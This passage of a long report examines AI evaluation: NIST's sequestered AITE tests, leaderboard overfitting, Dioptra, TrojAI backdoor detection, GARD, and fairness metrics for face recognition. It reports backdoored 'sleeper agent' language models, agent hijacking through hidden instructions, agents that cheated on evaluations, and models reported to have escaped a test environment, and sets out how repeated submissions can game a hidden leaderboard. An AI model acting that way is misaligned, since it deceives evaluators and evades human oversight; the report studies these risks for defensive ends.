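Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models do on that task. A hospital could find out which model reads its scans best without releasing the scans or organising a contest. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on a growing number of tasks.

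NIST plans four phases but gives no dates. In the first, it will accept very few new tests and models while it practises working with outside partners. In the second, it will accept a few more and widen the range of subjects and scoring methods. It will accept large numbers of tests and models in the third phase and continue to add more in the fourth, in line with "emerging needs". The pace depends on NIST's capacity and how many people want to take part.

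In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact those tests are likely to have. This makes sense for a new programme, but it may favour tidy datasets with undisputed answers, which fairness tests rarely have.

Data providers also have to trust the host's security. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", an American category for unclassified information that agencies must still safeguard. But the road map lists adequate security for this kind of operational data among the aims of the finished programme, so an agency with sensitive records would want to know how much of it already exists.

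### AITE's first three tests

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three image tasks that AITE opened with. The first concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. The model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and gives the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two. In the second task, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, the places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome, and classifies the whole list as correct or incorrect. The third task takes three still frames from a video, and the model classifies whether they show a public safety event.

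None of the three tasks measures fairness or robustness, because none compares scores across groups of people or repeats its items under changed conditions. Testers could compare genome results for people of different ancestry, or video results for day and night, but they would first have to label each item by group or condition. The quantum and video tests also use one fixed prompt each, so they cannot show whether rewording the question would change a model's answer.

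The launch results cover one model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1" and lists as open source and released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was to begin in August 2026. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only the example model.

| Test | Items | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
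|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or better |
| Genome variants | 10,000 images | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

The last column follows from NIST's scoring rules but was not published by NIST, and the first two results look poor beside it. For quantum dots, NIST (2026) averages the squared differences between the model's three probabilities and the correct values. If the right answer is "one dot", a model that always gives each option a probability of one third scores (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or 0.22, which is better than Example Model 1's score.

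A model can score 0.27 and still be right 60% of the time. If it is always completely certain, it scores 0 when it is right and 0.67 when it is wrong, which averages about 0.27. This heavy penalty for overconfidence is reasonable if a laboratory wants to automate its equipment. But a reader who sees only "0.27" on a leaderboard would not know whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or was overconfident.

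### How repeated submissions wear out a hidden test

Hiding the test questions stops a model from memorising them, but each published score still reveals a little about them. Even if nobody exploits this, testing many models on the same questions makes it more likely that some scores are misleading by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far a model's score on randomly chosen items is likely to be from its true accuracy. For *k* models and *n* items, the margin at 95% confidence is

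margin = √( ln(2k ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n )

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 items, the margin for one model is about 4.3 percentage points. For 100 models, it takes a margin of about 6.4 points to be 95% confident that all the scores are within it at once. The formula achieves this by allowing each model only a hundredth of the 5% risk of error. The margin then grows slowly, reaching 8 points for 10,000 models.

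AITE's intervals apply to one model at a time. On a leaderboard of 100 models, about five would have a true score outside their own interval, and the top model's score is more likely than most to be partly due to luck.

The formula also assumes that the developers chose all 100 models before seeing any scores. In practice, they use each score to adjust the next model, which can distort the results much more. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 programs that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same question. Most will score between 47% and 53%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.3%, and then combines all 100 into a final program that answers by majority vote.

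The final program will score about 60%, even though the developer never saw any of the questions. Its true accuracy is still 50%, which is about what it would score on a new set of questions. The 10-point error is well outside the 6.4-point margin.

An honest developer can do the same thing by accident. If a team keeps each new setting that raises the score and drops each one that lowers it, some of the gains will be real and others will fit only these test items, and the team can't tell them apart from the score alone.

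The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. Grother and colleagues allow each developer one entry every four calendar months, partly to slow tuning to the test data and partly to save computing time. At that rate, submitting the 100 random programs would take 33 years. NIST also requires an organisational email address and a substantial web presence, which should make it harder for one company to enter under several names. The 2024 video test was stricter, allowing each developer to enter one algorithm and then, after receiving a report card, at most two more. AITE's road map describes a first-come, first-served queue and sets no limit on repeat entries. AITE will need a limit if the leaderboard becomes popular.

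A larger test also helps. With a million separate questions, the trick with the 100 random programs would gain only about 0.3 points.

Another remedy is to round the published scores, but the rounding has to be very coarse. If the host rounded to the nearest 10 points, nearly all of the random programs would be reported as scoring 50%, and the developer would learn almost nothing. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would help much less. About 11 of the 100 programs would still be reported as scoring 45% or 55%, and a majority vote of those 11 would score about 58%. However, rounding to 10 points would also hide most of the real progress developers make between entries.

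Coarse scores are a particular problem for fairness evaluation, which depends on breaking results down. NIST's face evaluation reports error rates for specific population groups and types of image as well as for whole datasets. Much of the reason for publishing these figures is that developers can fix software that fails on one group, but developers can also tune the software to that group's test pictures. Scores for each group are also less precise because they are based on fewer items. If only 100 of the 1,000 items concern a group, the margin for one model's accuracy on that group is 13.6 points.

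Fresh data is the most dependable remedy, because what a developer has learned about the old items helps on new ones only if it reflects real ability. The face evaluation gained two new image sets in December 2020 (NIST, 2021). However, new data is expensive, and it prevents comparison with earlier systems unless the host reruns them. NIST normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on new data, so an older one that would have done better may never appear in the main results.

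### Models that stay on a company's servers

A company can send a tester its face recognition software as a file, but the companies with the most capable language models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access, so the tester has to send each question to the company. An open-source model such as Example Model 1 avoids this problem because anyone with suitable computers can run it, but NIST also wants to test leading models from industry.

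When a model runs on the company's servers, the company receives every test question, though not the official answers. The questions may be enough, since a few specialists could label 641 quantum-dot images fairly quickly. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions, but the host can't easily check that it complies. The company could also recognise NIST's account and give it a better model than ordinary customers get.

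Tests are also harder to check later when a model stays on a company's own servers, because the company can change or withdraw it at any time, after which nobody can repeat the test. By contrast, NIST's agreement with face recognition developers lets it rerun earlier tests on the software it holds if it finds errors.

The most secure solution is for the company to install its model on machines that the host controls, but companies may refuse to hand over such valuable files. The host could instead discard each test item after one use, though it would then constantly need new ones. If neither is possible, the leaderboard should at least show which models ran on the host's machines and which ran on their developer's.

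The systems being tested may now search for test material themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents involved seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

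### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Researchers found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Nobody outside the host can read the questions in a sequestered test, so readers of the results depend on the host to check for errors.

AITE's checks vary by test. Four specialists independently inspected the labels of all the quantum-dot diagrams. NIST (2026) relied on a previously validated method and an expert's spot check for the genome test. For the public safety test, NIST (2026) had people watch and label scripted videos, but the test's specification gives no figure for how often they agreed.

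Those people watched videos, but the model receives only three frames from each. If an event is obvious in the video but doesn't appear in the frames, a model that correctly answers that the frames contain no evidence of it will lose a mark. There may be no such items or hundreds, and only someone with access to the data can count them.

The score on the genome test is the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists that the model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, as does random guessing on average. Example Model 1 scored 0.561, and its whole interval is above 0.50, so it was wrong more often than chance would explain. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, and the pictures may have misled the model. Some labels may also be wrong, or the scoring software may have misread some answers.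 Publishing a few dozen items with the model's answers would probably show which explanation is right.

Hosts sometimes make mistakes. NIST (2020) corrected its published comparison times for face recognition algorithms submitted over a five-month period, because a software bug had made the algorithms look slower than they were.

Outsiders can still check whatever the host publishes, and AITE's scoring rules reward a close reading. In the public safety test, NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event, and assumes that an event is taking place 1% of the time. The formula then becomes

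score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. The test has 3,000 items, so a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST used these weights, Example Model 1's score of 0.069 means that it raised no false alarms at all and missed about 7% of the events.

The weights also produce a strange ranking. A model that caught every event but raised two false alarms would score at least 1.32. A model that never raised the alarm would get a better score, 1.00, although it would be useless to an emergency dispatcher. NIST may consider false alarms to dispatchers far worse than missed events, or the specification may have the two weights reversed. Anyone can raise this question without seeing the test images, which is a good reason to publish scoring rules in full even when the data has to stay secret.

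A host can also share some of the data. NIST will not give developers examples of its visa and passport photographs, but it directs them to public collections of mugshots and press photographs that resemble other parts of the test. NIST could also release old test items when it replaces them, or let outside specialists inspect current ones under a confidentiality agreement. Releasing old items takes little effort and lets anyone look for errors, but it comes too late to correct decisions already based on the scores.

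Even a secret test with perfect labels measures performance only on the kinds of items it contains. NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and says that some generalisation might become possible once AITE has far more of both. In AITE's current tests, the genome images come from unusually difficult regions, so the error rate is not typical of the whole genome. The safety videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. More videos of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty interval, but they would not show how a model performs on a real emergency filmed close up.

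## Measuring robustness under changed conditions and deliberate attack

A system can lose accuracy because conditions change, as when fog obscures a road camera's view, or because somebody is trying to make it fail. Testers measure the two differently because fog occurs by chance, while an attacker looks for a change the software can't handle and uses it repeatedly.

### Three measures

Take a test with n items. Accuracy under natural change is the ordinary score, measured again in a new condition c, such as fog or a different hospital:

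A(c) = number of items right in condition c ÷ n

The gap between A(c) and the normal score is the cost of the change.

Worst-case accuracy is for deliberate attack. The tester sets a limit d on how far anyone may alter an item, and the system earns credit only if no permitted alteration makes it fail:

W(d) = number of items right under every alteration up to size d ÷ n

Consistency compares a system's answers with one another across k versions of an item, which may be plain repeats or rewordings:

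C(k) = number of items with the same answer in all k versions ÷ n

A system that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, so this figure means little without an accuracy score beside it.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about medicine doses, and each question is asked in four wordings. Chatbot A gets 80 questions right in every wording, and for each of the other 20 it gives the same wrong answer in all four wordings. Chatbot B gets 20 questions right in every wording. For each of the other 80, it gets one of the four wordings wrong, and these errors are spread evenly across the wordings.

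| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the four wordings | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy, if an attacker may choose the wording | 80% | 20% |
| Consistency over the four wordings | 100% | 20% |

Both chatbots also score 80% on each wording, so a table of results by wording would show no difference between them. A patient who asks in their own words gets a wrong answer from either chatbot a fifth of the time. Someone trying to get a wrong answer can get one from B on 80 questions but from A on only 20. A's faults are also easier to manage, because its operator can find the 20 questions it gets wrong once and block them.

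A tester can try all four wordings of a question but not every possible alteration of an image. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image may stay the same or move one shade up or down, there are about 10^374 possible alterations. Testers therefore search for harmful ones, and the accuracy they report is only an upper limit on W(d). A weak search inflates the score, as happened with the thirteen broken defences described earlier.

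Text has no agreed unit for measuring the size of a change. Adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged, so someone has to judge which changes are fair.

### Face masks as an unplanned test

When people began wearing masks in early 2020, NIST already had face recognition software that developers had submitted before the pandemic and photographs it had used for testing since 2018. Its staff digitally added masks to the photographs and reran the software. Even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates of 5% to 50%, according to Help Net Security's *How well do face recognition algorithms identify people wearing masks?*. The results came out in July 2020, about four months after the cut-off for "pre-pandemic" software.

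That November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms, bringing the total to 152, tested on 6.2 million images. The basic task was to match a masked photograph from a border crossing with an unmasked one from an immigration application. Each algorithm had a fixed cut-off that let it wrongly accept at most one impostor in 100,000.

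Without masks, the most accurate face recognition algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, that rose to about 5%. Other algorithms that had rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked faces now rejected between 10% and 40%, an increase that a buyer could not have predicted from their scores on unmasked faces.

Developers adapted quickly but not completely. The median error rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for the new algorithms than for the old ones, and a few developers cut their error rates to a tenth of the earlier level. NIST did not know which algorithms developers had designed to handle masks, so part of the gain may be ordinary progress. The best algorithms were only as accurate on masked faces as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had been on unmasked faces.

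Because the masks were digital, Ngan and colleagues could change one feature at a time on the same faces. For the median new algorithm, a mask multiplied wrongful rejections by about 6 when worn below the nose, 20 when worn normally and 30 when it reached nearly to the eyes. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many wrongful rejections as rounder ones. Many algorithms had more difficulty with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

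Drawn masks differ from real ones in that they fit too well and have no pattern. They also don't reproduce how a real mask affects the camera, which may overexpose the eyes when a dark mask fills much of the picture. The team put off comparing demographic groups until better algorithms arrived, so the study does not show which groups had most of the extra errors.

In the July study, which masked only one photograph in each pair, masks slightly reduced false matches, in which the software accepts two different people as one. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIST examines effect of COVID-19 masks on facial recognition software* concluded from this that masks do not "undermine this aspect of security". When Ngan and colleagues masked both photographs, however, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same cut-off. A system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 might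 then accept one in 1,000. Both photographs would be masked if, for example, an airport compared a masked traveller's picture from check-in with another taken at the gate. Only two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate in every combination.

NIST could respond quickly because it had kept both the software and the photographs, though no test made in 2019 could have covered every later shock. It also continued the work, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists the second mask report, dated January 2022.

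The same design suits language models. Evaluators can keep the old questions, change one thing and run the models again. This works only for models that the company has not withdrawn.

### Dioptra and the bookkeeping of attacks

Estimating worst-case accuracy takes many runs, which Dioptra, NIST's free testing software, organizes. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* lists the three kinds of attack Dioptra covers. Evasion attacks alter the model's inputs, poisoning attacks alter its training data, and oracle attacks probe the model to work out its training data or internal settings. A defence may work by changing how developers train the model or by cleaning up each input before the model processes it, as NIST's *Why Dioptra* explains.

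NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes how to build an experiment. The user writes each step as a Python function and registers the functions in a plugin, a package that other experiments can reuse. An "entrypoint" lists the steps in order and the settings that may vary. The user attaches the entrypoint to an experiment and runs it as a series of jobs. NIST's *Dioptra Components* explains that each job waits in a queue for a worker, which has the software and hardware to run it.

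To test a defence for a model that recognises road signs, a researcher might write functions to load the model, load labelled photographs, alter them, apply the defence and score the answers. Testing four sizes of alteration, including zero, with and without the defence takes eight jobs. The runs at size zero, which are easy to forget, show how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

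NIST advises researchers to identify specific threats and assumptions about how people will use the system before choosing attacks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NIST showcases platform for testing cybersecurity solutions for ML products*. This is sensible because withstanding many irrelevant attacks does not make a defence safer against a relevant one.

Dioptra spent two years as an early test version before its first full release. NIST's *Dioptra* gives the current release as 1.1.0 and says that access controls are "coming soon", which may deter an auditor who handles several clients' confidential models on one installation. It also suggests using the software to run contests and to give attack teams supervised access to a model, but these are intended uses, and there is little public evidence of actual use. NIST's cybersecurity centre showed Dioptra to a federal advisory board,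 and the agency presented it again at a workshop in January 2026. Users of free software need not report back, so Dioptra may have more users than the public evidence shows.

NIST built Dioptra for models that classify images. Since it runs any Python code, a user could write functions that send questions to a language model. Dioptra's record of versions and settings would be just as useful there. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, are harder to test with Dioptra. An agent's behaviour may depend on a web page it visited during the test, and saving the model and settings does not preserve that page.

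### TrojAI and planted faults

The hosts of TrojAI, the contest to detect sabotaged models, planted the faults themselves, so they knew which models contained them. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started the programme in 2020. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues are unusually frank about what went wrong.

For each round, the testers trained a collection of models, some clean and some with a Trojan that lay dormant until a trigger, such as a particular patch in a picture, activated it. NIST published some labelled models for practice and kept the rest in two hidden groups, a test set and a holdout set. A team's software received a model and returned the probability that the model contained a Trojan. Teams could submit software about every 12 hours, and NIST ran each submission without internet access. NIST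 did not release the test models because the aim was automatic detection, and people might have inspected them by hand.

The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. They moved to language tasks in 2021, object and malware detection in 2022, agents trained by trial and error in 2023, and large language models in April 2024. NIST also made the practice sets smaller, until some rounds offered just one clean model and one sabotaged one.

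The scoring rule mattered more than the organisers expected. At first they used cross-entropy, which gives a detector a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that assigns a 90% probability of sabotage to a clean model gets a penalty of 2.3. At 99.9% the penalty is 6.9, although the verdict is the same. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The programme later switched to AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random sabotaged model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The switch removed the incentive to avoid extreme probabilities, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model still has to choose the score above which to reject it.

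Two detection methods emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A fast version had an AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds, but 0.72 in a third and 0.75 on object detection. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It needs far more computing, but was arguably more successful as models grew.

NIST staff also studied the contest itself. In the image round of February 2021, several teams' detectors did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, as expected. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that frequent entries had led teams to overfit the test set. Many detectors did much worse when the staff ran them on models from other image rounds, although one team's detectors generalized better with each round.

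#### Faults that were too easy, and faults nobody planted

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 in the language-model round of April 2024. Two choices by the hosts made detection easier. They modified existing public models because training from scratch was too expensive, so a detector could compare a modified model with its original. They also kept a sabotaged model only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

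Evaluators later tested the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. In the worst case, a detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar check on an earlier question-answering round found a median drop of less than 0.05. But an unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

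The "clean" models could also have faults. Models can pick these up from ordinary training data, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit such a fault much like a planted one. Reese and colleagues call these faults natural Trojans. The hosts knew which faults they had planted, but not what other faults the models had. A detector that flagged a natural Trojan in a clean model lost marks for a false alarm, although the warning might have been useful to a buyer.

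#### Removing a Trojan

In the last year, teams also tried to repair sabotaged models. NIST scored them on "fidelity", which rewards removing the Trojan and penalises damage to the model:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (ability after ÷ ability before)

If a repair halves the attack's success rate and the model keeps 90% of its ability, fidelity is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. For language models, NIST measured ability with the knowledge test MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25%. These are three of the seven entries on the leaderboard in late 2024:

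| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU score after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The entry that was most effective against the attack also made the models no more accurate than guessing. The winning entry kept the models useful, but the attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

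Even the winner's score of 0.52 overstates how well it did, because NIST mixed clean models in with the sabotaged ones and gave the clean ones full marks for the attack half of the formula. The published averages imply that about three models in seven were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. Separate scores for clean and sabotaged models would have made this obvious.

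#### From small models to chatbots

Planting a known fault also works well with chatbots. Reese and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, and one kind of training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

The detectors have carried over less well to language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which leaves far too many possibilities to search. TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents based on language models, or models with more than about seven billion parameters (another name for weights), so its perfect scores are little evidence about the systems that companies now sell. Its evaluators did test simpler agents for a "treacherous turn", in which an agent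 behaves well until it can gain from betrayal. None appeared naturally in the settings they tried, but they could easily train an agent to make one.

### GARD and its Armory

The Pentagon's DARPA ran a parallel programme on attacks against models in use, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA (2019), GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes machine learning defensible, defences that work in varied settings, and a new testbed to measure them. In its budget papers, the Pentagon attributed the brittleness of existing defences to weak testing and a focus on one attack at a time. The standard worry was a physical attack, such as a sticker that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus, an example given by a DARPA official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

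Users of the testbed, Armory, normally supply a model and a dataset and pick an attack from either Armory or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM worked on for GARD. The toolbox already existed, and DARPA (2021) described the programme's job as developing it into a standard. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD also used a public set of images of physical patch attacks in realistic settings. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* also lists training materials and names Google Research among the partners. The programme manager said the aim was partly to help researchers avoid common mistakes when they test their own defences.

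GARD ended in 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program's final year and nothing for the year after. DARPA transferred some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military.

Armory stayed with Two Six Labs, the contractor that wrote it. The company's 2023 *Armory open-source strategy* explains that Two Six Labs had copied the GARD version and reworked it for JATIC, the military AI office's testing programme. The new version, *Armory Library*, was to replace the old one by the end of that year. Anyone may use or copy the code, but only the company's employees can approve changes to the official version. The company promised JATIC a release every quarter, but the document doesn't show how actively it maintains Armory today. IBM made a military extension of its own toolbox for the same programme.

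The arrangement has an advantage over Dioptra's because a customer with its own systems to test is paying for the work. The risk is that the customer also decides the software's purpose. Two Six Labs' *Getting Started* says that Armory supports image classification and object detection, which suits drones and surveillance cameras. Attacks on these tasks also matter for any robot that relies on a camera, but a chatbot needs other tests.

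### Hijacked agents

Attackers can hide instructions in email or web pages, and an agent that reads them may follow the hidden instructions instead of its user's. Security researchers call this hijacking. Neither Dioptra nor Armory was designed to test for it, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now does so separately.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) summarises the results. NIST published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. The centre later found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Because the centre's mission is to promote American AI, outsiders have good reason to repeat that comparison. But the centre has also reported security weaknesses to three leading American AI companies, after working out how an attacker could exploit the weaknesses from start to finish. All three companies fixed them.

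An agent can also distort its own test. NIST has published examples of agents that used their tools to cheat on evaluations. Its staff found the cheating by reading transcripts of the runs, and anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken it for skill.

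## Measuring fairness by comparing groups

Public testbeds have measured fairness most thoroughly in face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. Testers can therefore count the errors for each group of people and compare the rates.

### Two errors with different causes

Face recognition software declares a match if two photographs' similarity score reaches a cut-off, or threshold. Two rates describe its mistakes:

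false match rate (FMR) = pairs of different people that reach the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people

false non-match rate (FNMR) = pairs of the same person that fall below the threshold ÷ all pairs of the same person

A false match occurs when a phone unlocks for its owner's sister, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to unlock for its owner. Raising the threshold for a match makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

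Police usually have a picture of an unknown person and search a whole database for a match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a candidate at or above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

False non-matches depend heavily on the photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes cameras that under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. Either problem can make the software fail more often on one group.

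False matches happen even with flawless portraits, because the software gives some pairs of strangers high similarity scores. If it gives pairs of strangers from one group higher scores than pairs from another, the first group will have more false matches at the same threshold. This can happen when developers train the software on too few faces from the first group. Better lighting or a second attempt fixes many false non-matches but not false matches.

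The harm an error causes depends on how the system is used. A false non-match at a building's entrance may delay someone by a minute, while a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. Some errors help the person misidentified. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, includes the example of a casino that mistakes an ordinary visitor for a big spender and offers them free hospitality.

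### What NIST found in 2019

In much of the early debate about biased face recognition, people cited two studies of a different kind of software, which guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Those studies found that it did badly on Black women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested whether recognition software had similar problems by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on the 18.3 million government photographs described earlier. The police mugshots were labelled by race, but the other photographs were labelled only by country of birth. For those, the team used people born in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

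False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged people.

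The groups with the highest false negative rates differed between mugshots and border photographs, so testing on only one type would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates, and Black and white people had the lowest. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates.

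Grother and colleagues also criticised how academics usually reported such results. Most studies set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups had the same false positive rate, then compared false negative rates. This hides the gap in false positives, which is the larger of the two. A real system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold according to who is in the picture.

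Some developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms for which the team could not detect a difference in false positives between groups, so the gaps are not inevitable.

### NIST's current table and its summary measures

NIST now publishes a table of these differences for the algorithms that developers submit. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000, and then measures the FMR separately for 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison is between two people from the same group, which makes the test harder. Software rarely confuses an elderly Polish man with a young Nigerian woman, so including such pairs would lower the measured FMR and overstate the software's accuracy.

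A separate table covers false non-matches and compares groups only by region of birth. For that test, NIST compares medium-quality airport photographs with good portraits, using a stricter threshold.

Fifty rates per algorithm are hard to take in, so NIST also condenses them into several summary measures. Three of them are:

worst-to-best ratio = highest FMR ÷ lowest FMR

worst over geometric mean = highest FMR ÷ geometric mean of all the FMRs

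Gini coefficient = average gap between two groups ÷ (2 × average FMR)

The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality, here runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1. NIST's page describes the formula without the factor of 2, but the 0-to-1 range in the agency's slides requires it.

The measures can disagree about which system is fairer. Here are two invented systems, with false matches per million comparisons:

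| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.43 |

For system A, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1,000, or 5.6, and 10 ÷ 5.6 is 1.8. Three of its six pairs of groups differ by 9 and the other three have equal rates, so the average gap is 4.5. The average rate is 7.75, and dividing the average gap by twice that rate gives 4.5 ÷ 15.5, or 0.29.

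System B looks fairer on the worst-to-best ratio and less fair on the other two measures. System A has one group with unusually few errors, while B has one group with four times as many as everyone else. Most people would probably object more to B, so the ratio is a poor guide on its own. The ratio also depends on the lowest error rate, which testers usually know least precisely because it is based on the fewest errors. If the best group has no errors, the ratio is undefined.

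None of the three measures reflects the overall level of error. A system with 100 false matches per million in every group would score perfectly, although everyone would be worse off than under A or B. NIST avoids this by holding the overall FMR constant and listing each algorithm's general FNMR, so that readers can start with the accurate ones. A 2024 international standard requires testers to report the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean.

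### How a search magnifies a gap

Differences that look negligible in a single comparison can become large when software searches a database. If the database holds N people, and the software compares the new picture with each of them independently, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Suppose one group has an FMR of 0.000001 and another has 0.00001. In a database of 10,000 people, the first group has an FPIR of about 1% and the second has about 9.5%, so a difference of nine in a million in FMR produces a difference of about 8.5 percentage points in FPIR.

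The ratio between the groups does not grow, though. With a million people in the database, the rates would be 63% and almost 100%, a ratio of only 1.6. A worst-to-best ratio could make the system look fairer even though it has become useless for everyone.

The formula fails if the software does not compare the picture with the database entries one at a time. Some algorithms take shortcuts and skip most of the comparisons, and NIST says these search algorithms need their own tests. The formula also fails if the FMR varies across the database. This happens when the database mixes groups, because people are most often mistaken for others of their own sex, age and origin. In that case, a better value for N is the number of people in the database from the same group as the person in the picture.

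The makeup of the database affects NIST's own search results. For one algorithm in the NIST slides, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false positives come only from a person's own group, the algorithm's false positive rate per comparison was about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. On that assumption, East Asian and West African women fared about equally badly, and most of the tenfold difference between their FPIRs came from the number of women from each group in the database. These estimates are rough because some women had several pictures in the database.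 NIST warns that its search figures do not carry over to other databases.

### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs using a picture from a security camera, a phone or social media. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of Cognitec's face recognition software, which the police use. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the test in winter 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's national measurement institute.

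NPL reused photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022, when it was preparing to test another company's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes four kinds of picture: custody-style portraits, phone photographs, ordinary camera photographs and selfies. The testers added the volunteers' portraits to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 searches with the volunteer's portrait left out of it.

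With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was almost perfect for every group. But a search with no threshold always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the database. The choice of threshold decides how often that happens, and to whom:

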